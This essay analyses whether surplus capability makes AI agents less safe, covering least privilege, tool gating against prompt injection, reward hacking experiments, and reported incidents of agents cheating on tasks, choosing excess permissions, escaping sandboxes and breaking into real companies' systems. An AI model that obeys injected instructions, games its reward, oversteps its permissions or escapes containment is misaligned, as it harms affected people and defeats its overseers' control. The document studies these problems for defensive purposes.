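Surplus capability does less to undermine arguments based on prevention. A payment system that rejects any refund above $50 will do so however capable the assistant is, although a more capable assistant might find a way around the limit that the retailer overlooked, such as issuing 20 refunds of $49. Arguments from disposition rest on how a model behaved in tests, so they must also explain why it would behave the same way in situations that the tests did not cover.

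### How much still rests on inability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three kinds of argument. One part covers the catastrophic harm that could follow from misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do serious harm without being noticed. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe.

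Anthropic considers the safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, which is when they would matter most. The arguments can also fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognised a test could hide a skill or behave unusually well, so the same problem would weaken the evidence on both capability and disposition.

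METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

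The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their judgement is still informative, because they accepted the company's conclusion but relied mostly on the one argument that better models will undermine.

METR had relied on the same argument before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

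Evidence of inability has since become harder to get. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not use the tests to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

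In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It added that the July models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

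These reviews are about catastrophes, where inability arguments have lasted longest. A general model is already capable of causing the ordinary harms that worry a retailer, such as giving bad chemistry advice or leaking an address.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Some safety engineers think the whole effort to make general models safe is misconceived. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, which he thought focused too much on the reliability of models.

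He starts from Leveson's idea that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, its operators and their procedures. Engineers work out what would be dangerous in a particular setting and only then decide what each component must do. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the setting, so on this view they can't claim that the model by itself is safe.

Dobbe then adds what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel, so designers keep adding functions and patching problems until nobody fully understands the result. Leveson thinks the worst problems are those where nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because even their developers can't explain how they work. Building products on rented models makes this worse, since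 it separates the people who made the software from those who know where it will operate. He would prefer simpler models, or no AI at all, for many safety-critical uses.

The best reply uses Dobbe's own premise that safety belongs to the whole system. If it does, then one unreliable or poorly understood part doesn't make the system unsafe. In his own example, AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but real-time measurements can correct them and pilots know how to handle sudden changes.

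Engineers can build this kind of protection deliberately. One method Agogino and colleagues describe is runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor typically watches a complex component that nobody has fully verified. If the aircraft approaches a safety limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup. The safety case rests mostly on the monitor and the backup, which engineers verify thoroughly, so nobody has to explain every weight in the network.

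This reply succeeds against the slogan. A general-purpose model that is safe in every possible use may well be a contradiction, but a system containing a general-purpose model can still be safe. Dobbe's considered view is also milder. Asked whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "in some ways, yes", and he allows that a system might be designed to keep unsafe outputs from doing harm.

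He is more convincing about how hard such a system is to design. A monitor needs a definition of danger that it can check in time. That might be a distance from the centre line on a runway, or an amount of money and a matching order number for a refund. Dangerous advice is much harder to define, and the monitor would probably have to be another language model, which would need its own safety argument.

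Containment also has to be set up correctly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. If the retailer sets up containment carefully, it could make a convincing case that its assistant won't give away money. It would still have to rely largely on how the model is disposed to answer when a customer asks which cleaning products are safe to mix.

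## Unneeded functions and permissions as targets for attackers

The accidents on Ariane 501 and at Knight Capital both took some bad luck, because an old function had to run in the wrong conditions. Attackers depend much less on luck, because they can look for conditions in which a function misbehaves and then create them. The argument that an unneeded function will probably never run is therefore reasonable if accidents are the only concern, but weak if someone is trying to make it run.

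Computer security has two old rules for limiting unneeded functions and permissions. Least privilege limits what a program may access, and least functionality limits which features it has. Least privilege carries over to AI agents quite well, but least functionality is much harder to apply because so many of an agent's features are inside the model.

### Least privilege and least functionality

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers with many users. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." In the paper's opening example, an airline's reservation agents need to make and cancel bookings, while its boarding agents also need to print the passenger list. The airline might not let reservation agents print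 that list, so that a police request for it goes to a suitably senior manager.

Saltzer and Schroeder mainly wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error. They add that limiting privileges also means fewer privileged programs will interact in unexpected ways, and investigators will have fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege. These benefits don't depend on predicting the attack. If the retailer's support assistant can email only the customer it is talking to, the retailer doesn't have to anticipate every message that might cause the assistant to send order records to a stranger.

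A second principle, fail-safe defaults, is to start with no access and list what to allow, rather than start with full access and list what to forbid. If the retailer forgets to allow something the assistant needs, a customer complains and someone fixes it, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

Saltzer and Schroeder treated their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should check that the resulting trouble is either under control or unimportant. This resembles the weak claim that surplus capability needs its own safety argument. On access, though, they were closer to the strong claim, since they wanted designers to justify granting each permission, not denying it.

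The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes least functionality in its catalogue of security controls, as CM-7. Under this control, organisations should configure a system to provide only what their mission needs, and prohibit or restrict a list of other functions, ports, protocols and services. In its discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-7 Mappings*, NIST warns that running several services from one component is convenient but riskier, and recommends one function per component where feasible.

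A general language model combines more functions in a single component than almost any other software. The retailer can still apply CM-7 to everything around the model, for example by switching off web search, file uploads and code execution if order questions don't need them.

### The confused deputy

Even a program that follows its instructions correctly can misuse a permission. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also contained the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

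The compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's permissions and its own, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare added the permission to write in the home directory, much as Power Peg became dangerous when Knight changed the program around it.

Tymshare had also given the compiler access to a whole directory when it needed only one file. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate token for each file it should write to. The token identifies the file and grants access to it, so the program never needs access to the whole directory. Security engineers call such a token a "capability", a sense of the word unrelated to what an AI model can do.

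The retailer's assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It acts for the customer but has the retailer's access to the order database. If its lookup tool can fetch any order, an instruction hidden in a return form could make the assistant retrieve other customers' records. The retailer can prevent this without changing the model by having the website attach the logged-in customer's identity to every lookup, so that the tool returns only that customer's orders.

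### Measuring an attack surface

A system's attack surface consists of the parts that an attacker can reach and use. Some parts matter more than others, so Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University proposed weighting each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to gain access to it.

A shop's website might have one page that can change any price and another that shows opening hours. On an invented scale, the pricing page might score 10 for potential damage and the opening-hours page 1. If reaching the pricing page takes an administrator's password and a code from a phone, the effort required might also score 10. Anyone can open the other page, so its effort score is 1. Each page's contribution to the attack surface is its damage score divided by its effort score, which is 1 for both. If the shop accidentally removes the password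 and the code, the effort score for the pricing page falls to 1 and its contribution rises to 10, although the software has no new functions. An owner who wants to keep a powerful function can therefore reduce its contribution by limiting the damage it can do or by making it harder to reach.

Manadhata, Wing and Dilsun Kaynar also proved that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*. The proof doesn't show how many of these attacks will succeed or how much harm they will do. Researchers still use the ratio. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* combines it with public records of real vulnerabilities to give each program a score between 0 and 1.

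Effort is the harder part of the ratio to estimate. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Trying them all would take a person at a keyboard a long time, but a computer trying a million a second would finish in less than half a second. They warned that many protections can't be analyzed this way, because attackers can get past them only indirectly, for example by waiting for a hardware failure or searching for a mistake, and how long that will take is very hard to estimate. The effort needed to attack a language model is hard to estimate too. Writing an instruction to it takes almost no effort, but the retailer has no formula for how many different instructions an attacker must try before the model follows one.

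### Removing unneeded code from ordinary software

Linux is a good test of whether removing unneeded functions makes a system safer. Its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and runs with full privileges, had more than 11,000 configuration options in the early 2010s. Companies that distribute Linux don't know what their users will need, so they switch on nearly everything. Ordinary users report fewer bugs in rarely used features, but attackers can still look for flaws in them.

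*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool that chooses a smaller set of kernel options for a particular job without editing the source code. An administrator runs the normal workload while Linux records which kernel functions it uses. The tool matches those functions to lines of source code, works out which options include those lines, and finds a consistent configuration that keeps them and omits most of the other code.

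They tried this on a web server and on a workstation that shared files over a network. To measure the attack surface, they mapped which kernel functions call which others. They started from the functions an attacker can call directly, followed every call, and stopped at functions that check for rights the attacker lacks. Everything they reached counted as attack surface. They did this for an attacker who controls an ordinary program on the machine, and also made a more pessimistic estimate that counts the entire kernel.

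| | Standard Ubuntu kernel | Web server | Workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files compiled | 8,670 | 1,121 | 1,423 |
| Lines of code, entire kernel | 6.1 million | 0.9 million | 1.1 million |
| Lines of code an ordinary program can reach | 2.4 to 2.5 million | 0.43 million | 0.55 million |
| Functions with a recorded vulnerability, entire kernel | 848 | 338 | 429 |

Across the different measures, the attack surface shrank by roughly 50% to 85%, with no noticeable loss of speed or stability. For example, the tailored workstation kernel left out a rarely used networking feature that had contained a flaw letting ordinary users take over the machine. Someone had published a working exploit for that flaw in 2010.

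On the web server, the tool removed 85% of the kernel's functions but only 60% of those with a recorded vulnerability. Kurmus and colleagues suspect that people find and report more flaws in code they use often. If so, the unused code probably contained more undiscovered flaws. That is plausible, but the unused code may instead have had slightly fewer flaws for its size, which would produce the same figures. Either way, more than 400,000 lines of code remained, and an attacker may need only one flaw in them.

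The method also requires a well-defined job. Ten minutes of recording was enough for the web server because it kept doing the same few things. Even so, the recording missed eight options that the kernels needed, and the researchers had to add them separately. A retailer that recorded a week of conversations to find out what its assistant needs would miss much more, such as the ability to read Portuguese if no customer wrote in it that week.

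### When removal leaves new material for attackers

Other tools remove unneeded code from individual programs, a practice researchers call debloating. Their developers often measured success by counting "gadgets", short fragments of a program's own code that an attacker who has found a flaw might reuse. A program with fewer gadgets seemed safer.

Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, checked this by using two debloating tools to make 21 slimmed-down versions of 13 programs. All 21 had fewer fragments than the originals. But every version contained fragments that the original didn't have, and these made up at least a third of the version's total. In about half of the versions, they were the majority.

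The new fragments are a side effect of recompiling the program. When a programmer deletes a few lines, the compiler may rearrange the surrounding instructions, which then contain different fragments. The total count shows only the net change, so it doesn't reveal how many fragments are new. An attacker needs only a few suitable fragments, so what they can do matters more than how many there are.

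Brown and Pande therefore also measured which kinds of operation the fragments could perform. In four of the 21 cases, the smaller program offered an attacker more kinds of operation than the original by at least one measure. One of these was a cautiously reduced version of libcurl, a widely used library for transferring data. When they put back two groups of features they had removed, the library was safer than the smaller version by most of their measures, even though it contained more unneeded code.

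This finding is narrower than it may sound, because the fragments are useful only to an attacker who has already found a flaw, and deleting code also removes any flaws in it. Most versions improved on some measure, and the heavily reduced ones generally did better on the kinds of operation available to an attacker. The study is good evidence that counting what someone has removed can mislead people about how much safer the program has become.

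Debloating can also break the program. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) found that only 13% of attempts (26 out of 200, according to Brown's 2024 presentation of the study) produced a sound and robust program, and that debloating typically did not improve security significantly. Many debloating tools use test cases to decide what to keep, so they may delete behaviour that the tests never exercised, and the same tests will not detect the loss.

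The kernel study had better results partly because Linux's developers had already divided the kernel into optional parts that they expected people to switch off. Debloating tools often have to find the boundaries between parts themselves. A neural network has no such boundaries between its functions, which is a reason to expect that removing a function from one will be at least as difficult.

### Withholding tools from an AI agent

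The tools around a model have clear boundaries. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method that shows an agent a tool only when the agent needs it and is authorised to use it. Despite the paper's title, the method withholds permissions and does not change the model's abilities.

They first give each tool a risk level. Tools that only read or search have a weight of 0. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, have a weight of 1. Sending, deleting, sharing and paying have a weight of 4, so that one of these steps counts for more than two reversible ones. Two measures of the attack surface follow:

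- Count = the number of visible tools with a weight above 0
- Weighted count = the sum of the weights of all visible tools

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the assistant has access to tools to read (0), draft (1), send (4) and delete (4) messages. The count is 3 and the weighted count is 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. If the assistant has access only to the reading tool, both are 0, and it can still write the summary. The other tools don't help with this task, but an attacker could use them by putting a hostile instruction in the email.

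Gating automates this choice at every step of a task. The software looks for a sequence of tools that leads from the current situation to the goal and selects the first tool in that sequence. If that tool is risky and the required authorisation is missing, the software hides it and offers a safer tool that could obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm a recipient. If no tool can obtain the authorisation, the software stops and asks for help.

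When several sequences would work, the software picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total weight of the tools used

Here λ (lambda) sets how strongly the operator wants to avoid risk. Suppose the agent could reach a goal in one step by deleting something, or in four harmless steps. The software takes the route with the lower score. With λ = 2, deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the harmless route scores 4, so the software takes the harmless route. With λ = 0.5, deletion scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the software selects it but then cannot carry it out, because it has no authorisation to delete anything.

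Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks involving calendars, emails and files, using a library of about 100 tools. They designed 80 of the tasks so that a risky tool would look tempting when the agent didn't need it or wasn't yet authorised to use it. They then placed hostile instructions in the content the agent read, with three wordings for each of these 80 tasks. The agent in this part of the study was a simple program that always obeyed a hostile instruction if it could see the tool needed to carry it out, so the results describe a worst case.

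| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Weighted count per step | Unauthorised tools visible, total per task | Hostile instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Those usable at that moment | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next one needed for the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
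| The next one needed, with gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five arrangements. Showing the agent only the next tool it needed, an application of least privilege, accounted for most of the reduction in risky tools, but a quarter of the attacks still succeeded until the researchers added the authorisation check. Choosing the ten tools that best matched the request cut the weighted count by more than 90% but stopped no attacks. As with debloating, a large reduction can still leave the attacker with everything the attack requires.

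A filter can also look safe because it blocks everything, so Iyer and Babu measured over-blocking in two ways. With λ = 2, the agent could see the next tool in their model solution 94% of the times it needed it, and no task that required an authorised action failed because the software withheld a tool. With λ = 0.5, half of those tasks failed, because the software kept choosing dangerous shortcuts that it then had to block. Overall task success fell to 89%, though no attack succeeded. An operator who set λ too low would probably notice, because legitimate work would start to fail.

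### What the test on seven models can and cannot show

Iyer and Babu then replaced the obedient program with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-OSS 120B and Nova Premier. Each model faced 240 attacks with gating and 240 with the filter that shows only the next tool needed. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of the attacks with the filter and in none with gating. All seven finished every task that required an authorised action. Gating used about 17% more text per task because obtaining authorisation took extra steps.

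The models varied about thirtyfold in size and had identical scores, but the experiment can't show whether more capable models are better at resisting prompt injection. The 25% comes from the test's design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks had a dangerous shortcut that the simpler filter would reveal. The test software also forced models to select a tool wherever the hosting service supported this, so a model that recognised the attack may have had no way to refuse if the dangerous tool was the only one on offer.

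Greater capability could reduce or increase the risk from hostile instructions. A more capable model may be quicker to detect that an instruction in an email is irrelevant to summarising it. It may also correctly interpret an obscure instruction that would have confused a weaker model, and carry it out more competently. Developers also train models to ignore hostile instructions, so if a newer model resists more of them, that training may be the reason rather than its general ability.

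A fair comparison would give each model both a harmless option and the dangerous one, and let the attackers adapt to each model. Unless the retailer has such results for the model it plans to use, it shouldn't count upgrading to a more capable model as a security measure.

Zero successful attacks is convincing for the simpler reason that no instruction can make an agent call a tool it has no way to call. That is almost true by definition, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software behaves as designed. Iyer and Babu devised the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that they still need to test the method on independent benchmarks.

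### Who is allowed to say yes

Gating a function moves the security problem from the model to the authorisation. The retailer's assistant might need the customer's confirmation before it can issue a refund. If the customer confirms by pressing a button while logged in, a hostile message can't supply that confirmation. But if the software also accepts an email saying the customer has confirmed, anyone who can send an email can authorise a refund.

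Iyer and Babu therefore allow only trusted sources, such as the user or a verification system, to grant authorisation. When they deliberately let hostile content forge an authorisation, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with no gate.

It can be hard to decide what counts as trustworthy. In the benchmark, the step that reads an email can also confirm the recipient of a reply, using verified information about the message rather than its text. This shows that the address is genuine, but not that the user wants to write to it. A real company would have to settle many such questions, and if it asked customers to confirm every small step, they would probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

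The method also does not protect against misuse of tools that the agent is authorised to use. A hostile instruction might change the amount of an approved refund or the address on an approved email, or distort a summary that the assistant writes using only its reading tool. Because each tool has a fixed risk level, the method can also miss harm from a combination of tools that are harmless on their own. Least privilege limits what an attacker can reach, but some of what is left will still be worth attacking.

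### Permissions can be withheld exactly, knowledge cannot

If the retailer disconnects the assistant from its email system, the assistant can't send email through it, however persuasive the request or capable the model. The retailer can check this by reading a short list of connections. It has to remove the connection completely, because if the software only hides the email tool from the model but still accepts calls to it by name, the model may be able to use it anyway.

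Knowledge inside the model cannot be disconnected as a tool can, and instructions and filters do not remove it. A model's abilities can also extend beyond its safety training, because pretraining covers almost every subject, while developers can train refusals only on the kinds of request they anticipate. Hernandez (2025), in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, proposes applying least privilege inside the model by specifying what it should retain and restricting everything else by default. This is much less exact than disconnecting a tool.

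Unneeded knowledge and unneeded permissions also make each other more dangerous. A tool that only looks up the current customer's order does the same thing however much the model knows. But if a tool can run any command on a computer, the model can use it to do whatever it knows how to ask for, so unneeded programming skill makes the tool much more dangerous. The agent might also use such a tool in unwanted ways without an attacker involved.

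A count of tools can hide this. Suppose the owner of the email assistant replaces its send and delete tools with a single tool that can run any command, and gives that tool a weight of 4. The count falls from 3 to 2 and the weighted count from 9 to 5, even though the assistant can still send and delete email and can now do far more. The retailer would do better to give its assistant several narrow tools, such as one that refunds a single order belonging to the logged-in customer, up to the price that customer paid. An attacker who took control of the assistant could then do little more with a model that programs very well than with one that can't program at all.

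## Extra ability when no attacker is present

The extra ability of the retailer's support assistant can cause trouble even when nobody attacks it. If its job is to clear the backlog of complaints, extra ability may make it better at finding shortcuts, such as marking them all as resolved. Safety engineers generally welcome margin beyond what a task requires, but it may be a liability in an agent that chooses its own methods.

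### How more options can lead to worse results

Suppose the retailer judges the assistant by the number of complaints it closes per hour, and that three methods are possible (the figures are invented):

| Method | Complaints closed per hour | Complaints settled per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Answer each complaint individually | 10 | 9 |
| Send every customer the same apology | 40 | 5 |
| Write a short program that marks everything as resolved | 2,000 | 0 |

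A weak assistant can use only the first method. A better one can also write a passable form letter, and one that can program can use all three methods. If each assistant picks the method that closes the most complaints, the number of complaints closed rises with ability from 10 to 40 to 2,000, while the number settled falls from 9 to 5 to 0.

The argument that extra options can't hurt therefore holds only for the score the assistant is trying to raise. If that score differs from what the retailer wants, extra options can leave the retailer worse off.

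The retailer could forbid the program, but it would have to anticipate every other bad shortcut too. Suppose each workable method has a 1% chance of being a bad shortcut the retailer forgot to forbid. An assistant that can find n methods has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of finding at least one such shortcut, which is about 5% for five methods and 95% for 300.

A shortcut does no harm unless the assistant takes it, and training can encourage it to. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward may come from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people will approve of. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits such a reward into two parts:

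r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer is, s is some other feature that people rewarded, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on acceptability. With α = 0.8, a plain, accurate reply with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 scores 0.74, while a charming but less accurate reply with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.76. Training will push a model that can write both replies towards the charming one, but a model that can't write charmingly will give the accurate one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a gap between the reward and what people wanted.

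Extra ability can also reduce the risk. A more capable assistant is more likely to understand that "clear the backlog" means settling the complaints, and it may find better honest ways to do that. Only experiments can show whether this benefit outweighs the added risk.

### An early experiment with flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They rewarded each network for one of nine flawed stand-ins for the real goal, called proxy rewards, and separately recorded how well it did on the real goal, called the true reward.

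They varied ability mainly by changing the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied how long networks trained on the Atari game, how finely a network could control a car's acceleration, and how much COVID testing the simulated city carried out.

Larger networks did worse on the true reward for five of the nine flawed rewards. For four of those five, performance fell abruptly because networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, for example, a network controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The goal was to keep the average journey time short, but the network was rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the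 average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people on the ramp were stuck.

The other measures of ability gave broadly similar results. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward, and more COVID testing lowered it slightly. In the Atari game, larger networks did no worse, but longer training eventually hurt.

Extra ability isn't always a problem when the reward is flawed. In one version of the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded networks for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and picked up more points by passing checkpoints.

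Early tests would have given a designer little warning of the failures. In most cases the proxy and true rewards tended to rise and fall together, even for networks that ended up exploiting the difference between them. Pan and colleagues built three automatic detectors that compared each network with a smaller, trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance at telling bad networks from acceptable ones on at least one of five tests.

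Two of the five failures are debatable. In the insulin simulation, larger networks protected the patient better from dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true goal was to minimise cost, though many patients would prefer the larger networks' choices. In the COVID simulation, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because early restrictions are politically damaging, though perhaps some mayors would still prefer them.

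These networks also had no information about what anyone wanted beyond the reward. A network trained only on the positions and speeds of cars can't infer that drivers want to get home, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what drivers want. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but it can't show how strongly the mechanism affects today's models.

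### Shortcuts and overreach in recent agents

Recent models take shortcuts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more. Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since cheating accounts for a larger share of successes when an agent can rarely succeed honestly.

Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack tasks more often. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models hacked tasks they carried out through a computer's graphical interface. The rate was 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20.6% for the less capable Sonnet 4.6, and 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the company's most capable model to date. However, Mythos Preview was told not to hack in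 these tests, and it is unclear whether the other two models were given the same instructions.

Agents have also exceeded their tasks outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation that involved hacking broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

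Anthropic's models have done similar things. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In four separate incidents during tests by an outside partner, Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Anthropic found that the models sometimes tried to stop the task and never pursued anything but the assigned exercise. This fits the widening-options mechanism better than the idea that they were pursuing aims of their own.

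These incidents aren't good evidence about ordinary work, because people had instructed the agents to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored, and these actions were also aimed at finishing the user's task. That rate is low, but a busy agent can produce 10,000 outputs fairly quickly.

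### Choosing more authority than the task needs

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of ordinary work. It gave ten models routine requests about email, online shopping and computer files, and a choice between narrow and broad permissions. The models worked with "skills", written guides to a kind of job that state what an agent may do and how.

In the first task, a model read short descriptions of 20 skills and picked one for the request. The correct choice was the least powerful skill that could do the job. In the second task, the model received a suitable skill with its limits written out in full, saw every tool available for that kind of work, and listed the tools it would use. Li and colleagues ranked the skills and tools on five levels, from only looking at something to bulk or administrative control, but didn't show the models these rankings or tell them to use as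 little authority as possible.

They also made the broad options tempting. A narrow tool might need the name of a particular folder, for example, while a broader one worked without it. Across the ten models, failure rates depended heavily on how clear the request was:

| Type of request | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill, clear request | 3.3% | 16.7% |
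| Choosing a skill, wording suggests a wider scope than needed | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Choosing tools, clear request | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| Choosing tools, a broader tool is more convenient | 75.0% | 97.8% |
| Choosing tools, request is close to the skill's limits | 71.1% | 96.0% |

Across all 600 requests in the first task, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 52.7%. Across the 1,543 requests in the second task, failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues conclude that newer, larger models don't reliably keep to the least authority a task needs, and that software outside the model should enforce that limit.

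The failure rates probably overstate the danger. No tools ran, so the study measured choices rather than harm. In the second task, picking any tool outside the reference set counted as using too much authority, even if the tool only read something. Empty or unreadable answers also counted as failures.

Li and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on every type of request, but not all of these failures are evidence that the larger model is less safe. In the second task, the share of answers that used too much authority was lower for the larger model (43.8%) than for the smaller one (58.8%). The larger model's total failure rate was higher because it gave no usable answer 22.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the smaller model, and a missing answer isn't overreach. The larger model did choose overly powerful skills more often in the first task,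 so its extra ability may have made it less safe there.

Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all eight types of request in the study, so the results don't show that greater ability generally makes models overreach. But greater ability hadn't stopped models from overreaching by the spring of 2026, when these two were current. If a customer asks the retailer's assistant to "sort out my orders", the retailer can't assume that a capable model will choose the tool that edits one order over the tool that edits all of them.

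### A more capable model that behaved better

The best evidence against blaming extra ability comes from Anthropic's later tests. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened these sandboxes, and the researchers placed something useful outside them.

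*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait could be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions could express urgency or include a request to search for something, but they never included an order to leave the sandbox or permission to use what was outside. A stronger sandbox surrounded the weakened one to protect real systems.

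The results differ greatly between models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. 杨 uses a narrower measure, use without a reasonable justification, and gives 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

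Lower ability does not explain Mythos 5.2's better behavior. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model is better at finding software vulnerabilities. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A company that cares whether an agent probes its defences at all would find that figure less reassuring than the 3.1%.

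### What comparing two models can show

Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 but behaved much better, so greater ability doesn't always lead to worse behaviour. The comparison can't show that ability had no harmful effect, though, because Anthropic also trained the two models differently.

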